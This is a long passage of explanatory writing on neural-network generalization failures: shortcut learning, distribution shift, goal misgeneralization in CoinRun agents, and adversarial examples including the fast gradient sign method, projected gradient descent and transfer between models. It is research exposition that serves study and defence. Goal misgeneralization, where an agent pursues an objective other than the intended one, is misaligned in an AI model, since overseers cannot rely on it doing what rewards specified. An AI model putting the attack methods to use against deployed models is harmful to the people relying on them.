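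Averaging the outputs of several models can reduce the disagreement. In one of the studies that Sanchez and colleagues collected, on images of the prostate, the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.017 for single models to 0.006 for averages. But averaging removes only what differs by chance from one run to the next. If we trained the two-sensor model from thousands of random starts centred on zero and averaged the results, the output on (1, 0) would be very close to 1, as it is after a single run from (0, 0), although the correct value is 2. Similarly, agreement between models does not show that they are correct, since networks that all judge digits by the colour of their ink will agree with each other.

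## Failure on inputs unlike the training data

The networks that judged digits by ink colour had learned a shortcut instead of the intended rule. The shortcut failed only under distribution shift, which occurs when the inputs a model receives in use come from a different distribution than its training data. Shortcuts explain many, but not all, failures under distribution shift.

### How a shortcut forms

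Suppose a model has to tell waterbirds (+1) from landbirds (−1). It receives two inputs, the bird's shape and the background, each +1 or −1. In the training images, shape always matches the label, and the background matches it 90% of the time. The model computes w_1·shape + w_2·background and predicts "waterbird" when this score is positive. The weights (1, 0) would classify every training image correctly, so the model doesn't need the background.

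Gradient descent raises the second weight anyway. With the usual measure of error for such tasks, the first step changes each weight in proportion to how often its reading matches the label minus how often it doesn't. That is 1 for shape and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the background. Later the second weight levels off near 1.1, while the first grows about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps. After a thousand steps of size 1, the weights are about 6.4 and 1.1, and the model is right on every training image. But if fog reduces the shape reading to a tenth of its usual strength, a landbird in front of water gets a score of −0.64 + 1.1 = 0.46, and the model classifies it as a waterbird. Removing this error would take many more steps, because the first weight would have to exceed about 11, and even a million steps would only raise it to about 13.3.

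Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that linear models of this kind can depend on a misleading feature even when the task is easy to learn without it. They traced this to statistical imbalance in the data, as in the example, and to geometric imbalance. The geometric kind arises because a solution with small weights may use the background for most images and treat the exceptions separately.

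A held-out test doesn't reveal a network's dependence on the background, because the background matches the label as often in the test images as in the training images. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) gives two examples with photographs of people. If everyone in the training set has black hair, hair colour doesn't help predict gender, but a network may still become less certain on photographs of people with grey hair. If hair colour is correlated with gender in training and the correlation is reversed in use, the network's answers reverse too.

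### New combinations, rare cases and values out of range

Researchers built the Waterbirds image collection to study such shortcuts. It contains both types of bird in front of both water and land. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 81.08% for ordinary training, but only 34.41% on one of the groups that go against the usual pairing. Guessing would give 50%, so the background must have misled the network more often than the bird led it to the right answer. *SpurAudio* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that learn to recognise a type of sound from one or five recordings. Accuracy fell when the background noise in the test recordings no longer matched the noise in the examples, and fell further when it matched the examples of a different class.

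A new combination pairs familiar features in a way not seen in training. Rare cases do occur in the source of the training data, so a held-out test can in principle include them, but they have little effect on the average result. The 42 lists on which the counting network failed were rare cases. The two kinds overlap, because a combination that seems new may have occurred a few times in training.

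Inputs can also have lengths or values beyond the training range. The training set has no examples of these, so the model can only be right if what it learned also holds outside that range. For example, the network that learned to shift sequences by one to five places failed on every shift of six to ten.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

An early study in medicine shows how much a shortcut can raise a held-out score. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both together. They used X-rays from an Indiana hospital group as an outside test. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it.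 An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Training data | AUC on the held-out test | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Pneumonia was far more common in images from Mount Sinai (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). Across the two training sources, Mount Sinai and NIH, about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Rating every Mount Sinai image as riskier than every NIH image, regardless of the lungs' appearance, would therefore give an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images. A network could do this, since Zech and colleagues trained one to recognise the hospital system and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources.

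The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, close to the figures for the networks trained on one source. Training on both hardly improved the network's ability to tell sick from healthy patients within a hospital, so the rise to 0.931 must come mostly from telling the hospitals apart.

To check this, Zech and colleagues selected patients so that the two sources differed only in how common pneumonia was. When the rate was 5% in both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its held-out test. When one source had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network did better on the held-out test but not in Indiana. In D'Amour and colleagues' terms, this failure is structural, because a network that ignored the hospital would have had a lower held-out score.

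The network trained on both sources had the largest drop in Indiana, but it also scored highest there, so it was still the best choice for Indiana. Its drop mainly shows that its held-out score was too optimistic. The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia, and the two smaller drops were not statistically significant. The three sources also labelled their images differently, which may explain part of the difference in scores.

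A network's performance can drop even within the same hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports on a network that detected COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second set covered a period that ended almost a year later.

Sometimes the relationship between inputs and correct outputs itself changes. In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) used simpler models than neural networks to predict how strongly gene activity would respond to an experimental treatment. The rank correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.442 on held-out measurements from day 2, but only 0.008 on measurements from day 7. The researchers attribute the drop to a change in how the measurements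 relate to the response, which better use of the day-2 examples would not have revealed.

### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to obtain a reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing agents on new levels. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is its only source of reward.

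In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable but acts as though its objective were different from the one the rewards defined. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

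An agent that always runs to the right will touch some coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference is small and could reflect greater skill at staying alive.

The game's reward was correct wherever the coin was, so in one sense the designers had specified the goal completely. But the agent trained only on levels where "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward, so its finite set of examples left open which rule was intended.

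Training on more varied levels can separate the rules. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also find coins elsewhere. A little variety helped less in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues always put cheese in the upper right corner during training, and the agent learned to go to the corner. It kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

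In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so this is hard to call an error.

### Programs that run longer than those in training

*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small transformer trained to execute programs in MicroPy, a simple programming language the researchers designed. The training programs were random, and the step-by-step record of each had at most 128 lines. The researchers then tested the network on human-written programs for tasks such as multiplying binary numbers and solving small logic puzzles. The records for these programs had up to 7,552 lines, and the network produced all of them without an error.

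This worked because the network carried out one small step at a time, such as looking up the value of a variable. A method called PENCIL erased finished work, so no step's input exceeded 4,096 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). The programs were about sixty times as long as those in training, but they consisted of the same kinds of step.

Xu and colleagues also describe failures that occurred when the training data contained too few examples of certain steps. In one test, a network had to copy a list of about 52 assignments, longer than anything it had written in a single step during training. It copied 107 tokens correctly, wrote `obj182` instead of `obj47`, and then copied the remaining roughly 200 tokens correctly. The correct name was in the input but was not among the network's ten most likely choices. The output looked normal because `obj182` was also a valid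 name.

Another test program called a function that takes no arguments, which no training program had done. The network made 7 errors in 3,544 lines, or 0.2% per line, but the program still failed.

The network with the perfect results made neither mistake, because its training data included long lists and calls without arguments. Xu and colleagues had anticipated both gaps from the design of their language. A hand-written interpreter, like the hand-written counting program, would work the same way for lists of any length. The perfect results come from a single training run on a limited set of programs, and Xu and colleagues do not claim that the network is correct for programs of any length.

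### Evidence that better models are better elsewhere too

Despite these cases, held-out accuracy was a very good guide to accuracy on other inputs in a large comparison. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on held-out data from their training source and on shifted inputs, including newly collected photographs of the same kinds of object, satellite images from later years, and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places.

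General theory allows a model with 90% accuracy on one data source to have anywhere from 60% to 100% accuracy on another that differs from it by 0.3 on a standard scale of distance. But when Miller and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on one source against their accuracy on another, using axes that stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, the points lay close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.997 for one set of new photographs in the style of CIFAR-10, 0.996 for a new version of the larger collection ImageNet, and 0.984 for the satellite images.

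Models often did worse on the shifted inputs, but by an amount predictable from their accuracy on the original inputs. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other, the models fell close to a straight line. Older methods, such as copying the label of the most similar training image, fell on the same line as deep networks. Longer training, more data or a different network size moved models along the line, not away from it. Models that had learned different shortcuts would probably be more scattered. However, the line doesn't rule out shortcuts, since models that all share one could lose accuracy together.

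Models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line on the wildlife photographs, but the usual line on the satellite images. Training on broader data had a bigger effect. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the internet. It was about as accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs as a standard network trained on them, and far more accurate on sketches and other unusual pictures. One likely reason is that the internet contains many sketches, so sketches were more like CLIP's training data than the standard network's.

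### Exceptions, and whether the benchmarks test the right shifts

Miller and colleagues found an exception in models trained to detect tumours in tissue slides, which hospitals stain and scan differently. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The differences remained wide when the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model. Strongly altering the training images reduced the differences but did not remove them.

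Held-out accuracy can even favour the model that does worse on new data. In Coloured MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, colour matches the label in 90% of images from one training source and 80% from another, but in only 10% of images from the test source. A model that uses only colour is therefore right 85% of the time in training, on average, and 10% of the time in the test. If enough labels are wrong that a model using only shape is right 75% of the time in every source, a developer who selects models by held-out accuracy will choose the one that uses colour.

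Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that in several real data sets, models with higher accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution sometimes had lower accuracy on data from other distributions. They point out that researchers who select models by held-out accuracy will, in these cases, miss the models that do best on other distributions and never notice the reversal. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with features irrelevant to the task can be enough to make the relationship negative.

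A related dispute is whether special training methods help with distribution shift. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that ordinary training, done carefully, matched the best results. The special methods may not have worked, or the datasets may have contained few of the shifts those methods were designed for.

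*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) gives some support to the second explanation. The usual methods did badly on the reversed source in Coloured MNIST. Adding a training source in which colour matched the label 70% of the time left a large gap between the worst and typical results, but adding one in which colour mostly matched the opposite label nearly closed it. A ranking of methods can therefore depend on whether the test reverses a shortcut and whether the training data include such a reversal.

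Because the new cameras, places and years in Miller and colleagues' comparison were not chosen to make a shortcut fail, they are more typical of everyday use than Coloured MNIST but less informative about what happens when a shortcut fails.

### Sentence form in language models

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examines whether language models rely on the grammatical form of a question instead of its meaning. It gives the example of a model that answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech.

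In the main experiment, the researchers trained existing OLMo-2 models on about 21,600 further statements. Each type of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a book's genre, had its own sentence form. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 94% of the statements correctly in their usual form. Accuracy fell to 40% when the researchers put a fact into the form of another type. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the same form barely changed accuracy (93%), but replacing them with random words reduced it to 13%.

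The size of the drop is hard to interpret. To remove other clues, the researchers had written neutral sentences that said only that one thing was related to another, so a sentence about what Paris is "related to" could correctly end with France or many other things. Sentence form was the main clue to which fact they wanted, so it isn't surprising that the models used it.

Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on an existing task, judging the sentiment of short messages. With slightly reworded instructions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.69 on familiar sentence forms and 0.36 on others. GPT-4o-mini fell from 1.00 to 0.44, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both. But they counted a form as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it and unfamiliar if it had not, so some drop was likely whatever the cause. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on these tasks,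 and they tested no reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The experiment is weak evidence about GPT-4o and provides little information about newer systems.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports on two fairly small models that answer questions about images. After further training on examples of many shortcuts, both did better on types of shortcut missing from those examples, but worse on ordinary images. The models may have learned a new shortcut, such as avoiding the obvious answer.

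A model that can write and run code has another way to deal with unfamiliar lengths. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the source code of MicroPy and asked it to predict 996 individual steps. The model wrote its own version of the language's rules in Python and used it to predict 72.6% of the steps exactly. The errors came from differences between its program and the real rules, which a programmer could find and correct.

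The failures in CoinRun and MicroPy went away when researchers added examples of the missing kind, which they could do because they knew what the training data lacked. Outsiders rarely know what the leading language models were trained on, so when one answers an odd question correctly, they often can't tell whether it learned a more general rule or was trained on similar questions.

### Confidence scores and detectors

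Failures on unfamiliar inputs would do less harm if models gave a warning. Most classifiers report a probability with each answer, which people often read as a measure of confidence. In the bird model, the probability of "waterbird" is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). For a picture of water without any bird, the shape reading is 0 and the score is 1.1, so the model gives "waterbird" a probability of 75%. The probability depends on how strongly the model's features favour an answer, whether or not those features still indicate what they did in training.

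Some methods adapt a model to new, unlabelled inputs by making its answers more confident. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran one such method five times on heavily blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. The entropy of the model's answers, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one answer, ended almost the same in all five runs, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Because the method deliberately reduces entropy, this is a severe test of whether a model's confidence can warn of errors.

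Comparing several models can work better. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the rate at which networks agree on shifted inputs often follows a line much like the one for accuracy, and agreement can be measured without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares many methods of predicting accuracy on shifted data. On one collection of images, an agreement method's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.92 with their actual ranking, depending on the category. But the methods failed on data in which a misleading feature was strongly linked to the label. This is unsurprising for agreement methods, at least, because networks can rely on the same shortcut.

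Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, looked for warning signs during training. Small networks had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and a coloured pixel in the corner of each image indicated the answer. In many runs, accuracy with and without the pixel rose together at first, and accuracy without it fell only later; in others it never fell. A simple statistical model used the preceding 100 training steps to predict whether a gap between the two accuracies would open within the next 200. It was right 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but only 58% on a different type of network.

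Detectors are meant to flag inputs unlike the training set. This should be easiest when the input is completely different, such as a photograph of a house number given to a bird classifier. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) distinguishes such inputs from those that contain only the shortcut, such as a landscape without a bird. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle may be even harder to detect, because only the arrangement is unfamiliar.

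A detector may also flag inputs that the model handles correctly. A MicroPy program that runs for 7,552 lines is unlike any program in the training set, but the network executed it without error. False alarms are a particular problem when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, which is a common setting, and catches 90% of unfamiliar ones. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, then among 100,000 inputs it will raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

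## Failure on crafted inputs

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker chooses because a model gets it wrong. The attacker can often use the model itself to find one. In the most studied kind, the attacker takes an image that a network classifies correctly and changes it so little that people still see the same thing, but the network gives a different answer.

### How a search finds errors that random tests miss

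Suppose a model computes the score

w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n

and answers "yes" when the score is positive. An attacker may change each x_i by at most ε. Changing x_i by δ_i changes the score by w_i·δ_i. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. Each input then contributes ε·|w_i|, for a total increase of

ε·(|w_1| + … + |w_n|).

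The opposite changes lower the score by the same amount. With 1,000 weights of size 0.1, some positive and some negative, and ε = 0.01, the score can move by 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1. An attacker can therefore turn a score of 0.5 into −0.5 without changing any single input by more than 0.01.

A tester who moves every input up or down by 0.01 at random will almost certainly miss this error. Most of the 1,000 contributions of 0.001 cancel, so the score typically moves by only about 0.03. The chance that it falls by 0.5 or more is below 1 in 10^54.

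The same idea works for neural networks. Training calculates how the error changes with each weight, and a very similar calculation gives its rate of change with each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this for an attack called the fast gradient sign method. It leaves the weights alone and replaces the image x with

x + ε·sign(∇_x J),

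where J is the error and ∇_x J lists its rate of change with respect to each pixel. Every pixel moves by ε in the direction that increases the error. For a weighted sum, this is the worst possible change of that size. For a network it is an approximation, because the rates themselves change as the image changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method's purpose is speed, not finding the smallest change, and that several smaller steps give better results. Most later experiments take repeated steps while keeping the total change within ε, a method called projected gradient descent.

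Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the first findings in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, using a slower search. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, and found a hardly visible one for every image they tried. One small network for classifying handwritten digits had an error rate of 1.6% on new digits. Crafted changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every training image, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors on the same images.

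Goodfellow and colleagues then showed that a single step could make a network misclassify most inputs. With ε = 0.25, their method gave a digit-reading network an error rate of 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A change of this size is visible, but people can still read the digits. Training the network on digits with random noise of up to the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another.

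A network can fail on these inputs and still score well on held-out data, because ordinary photographs almost never contain noise that shifts every pixel in the harmful direction. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors might be extremely rare but close to almost every image, much as there are rational numbers close to every real number. Goodfellow and colleagues disagreed, because when they gradually increased ε, the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range, so the errors seemed to fill broad regions. In the example above, many different changes would lower the score enough, as long as they shifted most pixels in roughly the harmful direction.

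### Linearity and the number of inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear, although many researchers had suspected extreme non-linearity. Developers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train, but many small changes to the inputs of a nearly linear function can add up to a large change in its output. The success of attacks that take a single straight step supports this explanation, as does a result for radial basis function networks, which respond strongly only near particular points. One such network had an error rate of 55.4% on crafted digits, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was only 1.2%. The researchers couldn't train deeper versions that both resisted attacks and fitted the training set well.

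A linear model with many inputs is not necessarily fragile. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran describes artificial images that are nearly all black or nearly all white. Each has 3,072 values, all close to −1 or all close to +1, with random variation of up to 0.1. A linear model that adds up these values still classifies an image correctly if each value changes by less than 0.9. Having more values increases the attacker's effect on the sum, but it also increases the difference between the sums for black and white images. A linear model is fragile when its weights respond to many tiny differences instead of a large, consistent one, so the question is why training produces such weights.

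### Too few examples

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues argued that learning to resist attacks can take more examples than learning to be accurate. For example, suppose each input has 100,000 values, and each value averages 0.1 for "yes" inputs and −0.1 for "no" inputs, with random variation ten times as large (a standard deviation of 1). A linear model that uses one "yes" example as its weights is right on about 99.9% of new inputs, because the small differences add up while the random variation mostly cancels out.

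But those weights consist mainly of the random variation in a single example. This does little harm on an ordinary new input, but an attacker can exploit every weight. Changing each value by about 0.0125 is enough to flip the answer on a typical input. With unlimited examples, the weights would all be equal and the attacker would need changes of 0.1, eight times as large. The extra examples would raise accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at the held-out score would see almost no reason to collect them.

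Mistakes in the labels can have a similar effect. Nakkiran trained a standard image network on 10,000 of the black and white images, 10% of them with wrong labels, until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per value then flipped its answer on almost every test image, although the simple linear model tolerates changes ninety times as large. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network resisted attacks. Fitting the wrong labels therefore made this network vulnerable, in addition to the lack of nearby examples to correct it.

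### Inputs that the examples leave open

Goodfellow and colleagues write that ordinary training "does not specify that the chosen function be resistant to adversarial examples". One could state such a requirement without defining any class of object. For example, digital images often store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than one level. A set of labelled photographs doesn't contain this partial specification.

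They also tested a digit-reading network on inputs much further from its training data, using 10,000 images of pure random noise for which no training example specified an output. For 98.35% of them, the network gave some digit a probability above one half, and its average confidence in these answers was 92.8%. It classified 45.3% of the images as 5 and none as 8. Adding noise images to the training set reduced the error rate on such images to zero without making the network worse at reading digits. The new examples settled the output for typical noise, but a gradient sign step could still alter a noise image so that the network took it for a digit.

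### Predictive patterns that people don't use

According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, many crafted images exploit patterns that do predict the labels in the training examples. The paper defines a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image x, scaled so that its average is zero. If each image has a label y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) is clearly positive. It is robustly useful if the average remains positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. For instance, a texture might occur mainly in photographs of cats but be so faint that an attacker can erase or reverse it invisibly. Training for accuracy does not favor ears over such a texture if both predict the label equally well.

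To test whether crafted changes contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person. They started with an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they chose a different class, altered the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and used that class as the new label. For example, a picture that still looks like a dog might be labeled "frog".

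In one version of the experiment, all pictures from one class were given the same new label, so that every dog, for example, was labeled a frog. A new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 43.7% of unaltered photographs, where guessing would give 10%. Someone who learned from the visible content would call ordinary dogs frogs and get everything wrong. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of frogs.

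Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set of images that kept mainly the features used by a network already trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some resistance to attacks. Training data can therefore make a network more or less vulnerable even when the training method stays the same.

### Replies to the relabelled-data experiment

Some of the effect may come from faint traces of ordinary visible features, known as robust features, in the small alterations. In another version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels at random, so the rest of the picture had no relation to the label and even a faint trace was informative. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy in that version. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019),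 Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept this but point out that it can't explain the version in which every dog becomes a frog, because there the visible features consistently indicate the wrong class.

Nakkiran showed that not all crafted images contain useful patterns. He changed the search to push one network towards a wrong answer while keeping ten others on the correct one, then repeated the relabelled-data experiment with the resulting images. The new network was right on only 2.5% of ordinary photographs and gave the shifted label, such as "frog" for a dog, on 75.9%, so it had learned from what people can see. When he used the usual attack, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so that network also learned a good deal from the visible content. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed useful patterns were the only cause of vulnerability, and agree that overfitting and too few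 examples can also cause it.

There is also some doubt about how useful these patterns are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built image sets that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They trained networks on these sets using ordinary training with labels, contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same picture, and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. They then added a simple classifier to each network. The table gives each network's accuracy on one collection of photographs as a share of the accuracy after the same kind of training on natural images.

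| Training method | Mainly robust features | Mainly non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| Contrastive learning | 77.5% | 7.4% |
| Diffusion model | 86.1% | 14.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts for one kind of training than real properties of the objects. They took both kinds of feature from networks trained with labels, which might favour that method, but the robust features worked well with all three. They also found that networks trained on the supposedly robust images had little resistance to stronger attacks, which weakens the result from the reverse experiment.

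Even so, the relabelled-data experiment complicates the explanation from incomplete specification. If a faint texture predicts the label in ordinary photographs, the examples don't leave open whether a network should use it, and a network that does may score higher on a held-out test. D'Amour and colleagues would then call the failure structural, like the pneumonia detector's failure when it recognised hospitals. The examples leave out the requirement that answers shouldn't depend on patterns people can't see.

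### Features that share units

More recently, researchers have looked for the cause in how networks store information. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, and a network can represent a feature as a direction in the space of these lists. When a network represents more features than there are numbers in the list, which is called superposition, the directions can't all be at right angles, so the features interfere with each other.

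Suppose a layer with two numbers represents feature A as (1, 0), feature B as (0, 1) and feature C as (−0.6, 0.8). An input with 0.6 of A and 0.5 of B gives (0.6, 0.5), and the network correctly reads more A than B. Adding 0.1 of C changes the result to (0.54, 0.58), and the network now reads more B than A, although the amounts of A and B haven't changed. If the three features rarely occur together in the training data, the overlap causes few errors there, so training does little to remove it. An attacker can create the combinations that the data lack. Superposition may be one way that training determines how a network behaves on inputs its examples don't cover.

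Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task where each input contains some amount of evidence for each class and the correct answer is the class with the most. This let them recalculate the correct answer after every attack. When the middle layer had as many numbers as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer numbers, attacks succeeded, and their directions were close to the best ones calculated from the overlap between classes (similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction).

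In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack, and training on attacked inputs reduced superposition. In a standard image network, they could test only the effect of training. They couldn't measure superposition directly, so they used a tool that tries to split a network's activity into separate features. The tool did better on networks trained to resist attacks, which suggests that those networks had less superposition but doesn't show that superposition made the other networks vulnerable.

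Stevinson and colleagues also trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they measured the effect on classes other than the original and the target, and compared it with what the overlap predicted. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two numbers, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The networks with ten numbers were still vulnerable, since these figures come from successful attacks, but overlap in that layer explains little about how the attacks worked. They claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

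### What transfer between models shows

An input crafted to fool one network often fools others, a phenomenon called transfer. If the training examples don't determine the output for images close to a photograph, and each training run settles it arbitrarily, this should be rare. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum post, compares such errors to bugs in a hastily written program that passed its tests, but notes that this comparison is hard to reconcile with transfer.

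Szegedy and colleagues found some transfer even between networks with no training examples in common. They split 60,000 handwritten digits in half and trained the same type of network on each half. Changes that always fooled the first network gave the second an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. This effect was small, but when they enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size gave 2.7%.

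Different networks also tend to make the same mistake on a crafted input. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a linear classifier both misread a digit crafted against the deep network, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the radial basis function network, the figure was 54.3%. Two models with unrelated errors would agree about 11% of the time if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, and more often in practice because some digits look alike. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task.

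Other errors seem particular to one network. Nakkiran crafted images to fool one network while keeping ten others correct. The images fooled that network 98.6% of the time but produced the intended wrong answer in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the usual attack. The new network differed from the original only in its random start and similar details. This agrees with D'Amour and colleagues' analysis of random-feature models, in which researchers could choose a shift that mainly harmed one model.

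The model with two sensors shows how one network can have both kinds of error. Two training runs gave the weights (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1). Raising both readings by ε raises both models' outputs by 2ε. Raising the first reading by ε and lowering the second by ε raises the first model's output by 0.2ε and lowers the second's by 0.2ε. With thousands of inputs, these small differences can add up to a different answer. The usual search mostly follows what the runs' weights have in common, so many of the errors it finds transfer, while Nakkiran's search targets the differences.

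Stevinson and colleagues tested most directly why networks share errors. They trained small networks from different random starts on the same kind of artificial task and varied only how often evidence for different classes occurred together. When the evidence for each class was independent, the networks arranged the classes differently in each run, and attacks on one network succeeded on another only 5% of the time. When evidence occurred together in pairs, which restricted the arrangement somewhat, 33% of attacks succeeded. When a pattern across all classes left only one arrangement, apart from rotations that make no difference to an attack, 98% succeeded. Attacks therefore rarely transfer when the data allow each run to learn a different function, as the simple prediction implies, but usually do when the data and the training method together lead every run to nearly the same function. These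 networks were very small, and the researchers designed the data to produce clear differences.

Shared training data don't fully explain why inputs crafted against one network also fool others. Li and colleagues found that inputs crafted against a network trained by one method hardly transferred to networks trained by another on the same images. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between closely related designs, such as two sizes of the same type of network, which learn very similar features. It also finds that changes crafted against networks trained to resist attacks transfer more widely, and attributes this to those networks' reliance on more meaningful parts of the image. *RobustBlack* (2024) cites earlier findings that attacks crafted on ordinary networks don't transfer to networks trained to resist attacks. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that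 attacks on the input can transfer, while attacks on a model's internal representations transfer only if other models arrange those representations similarly. Crafted text that makes one language model fail can also work against others.

Transfer is therefore evidence against the idea that training fills gaps arbitrarily, but the examples may still leave gaps. When the examples don't determine an output, a bias shared by every training run can lead each run to the same wrong output, as in the two-sensor model when training starts from zero.

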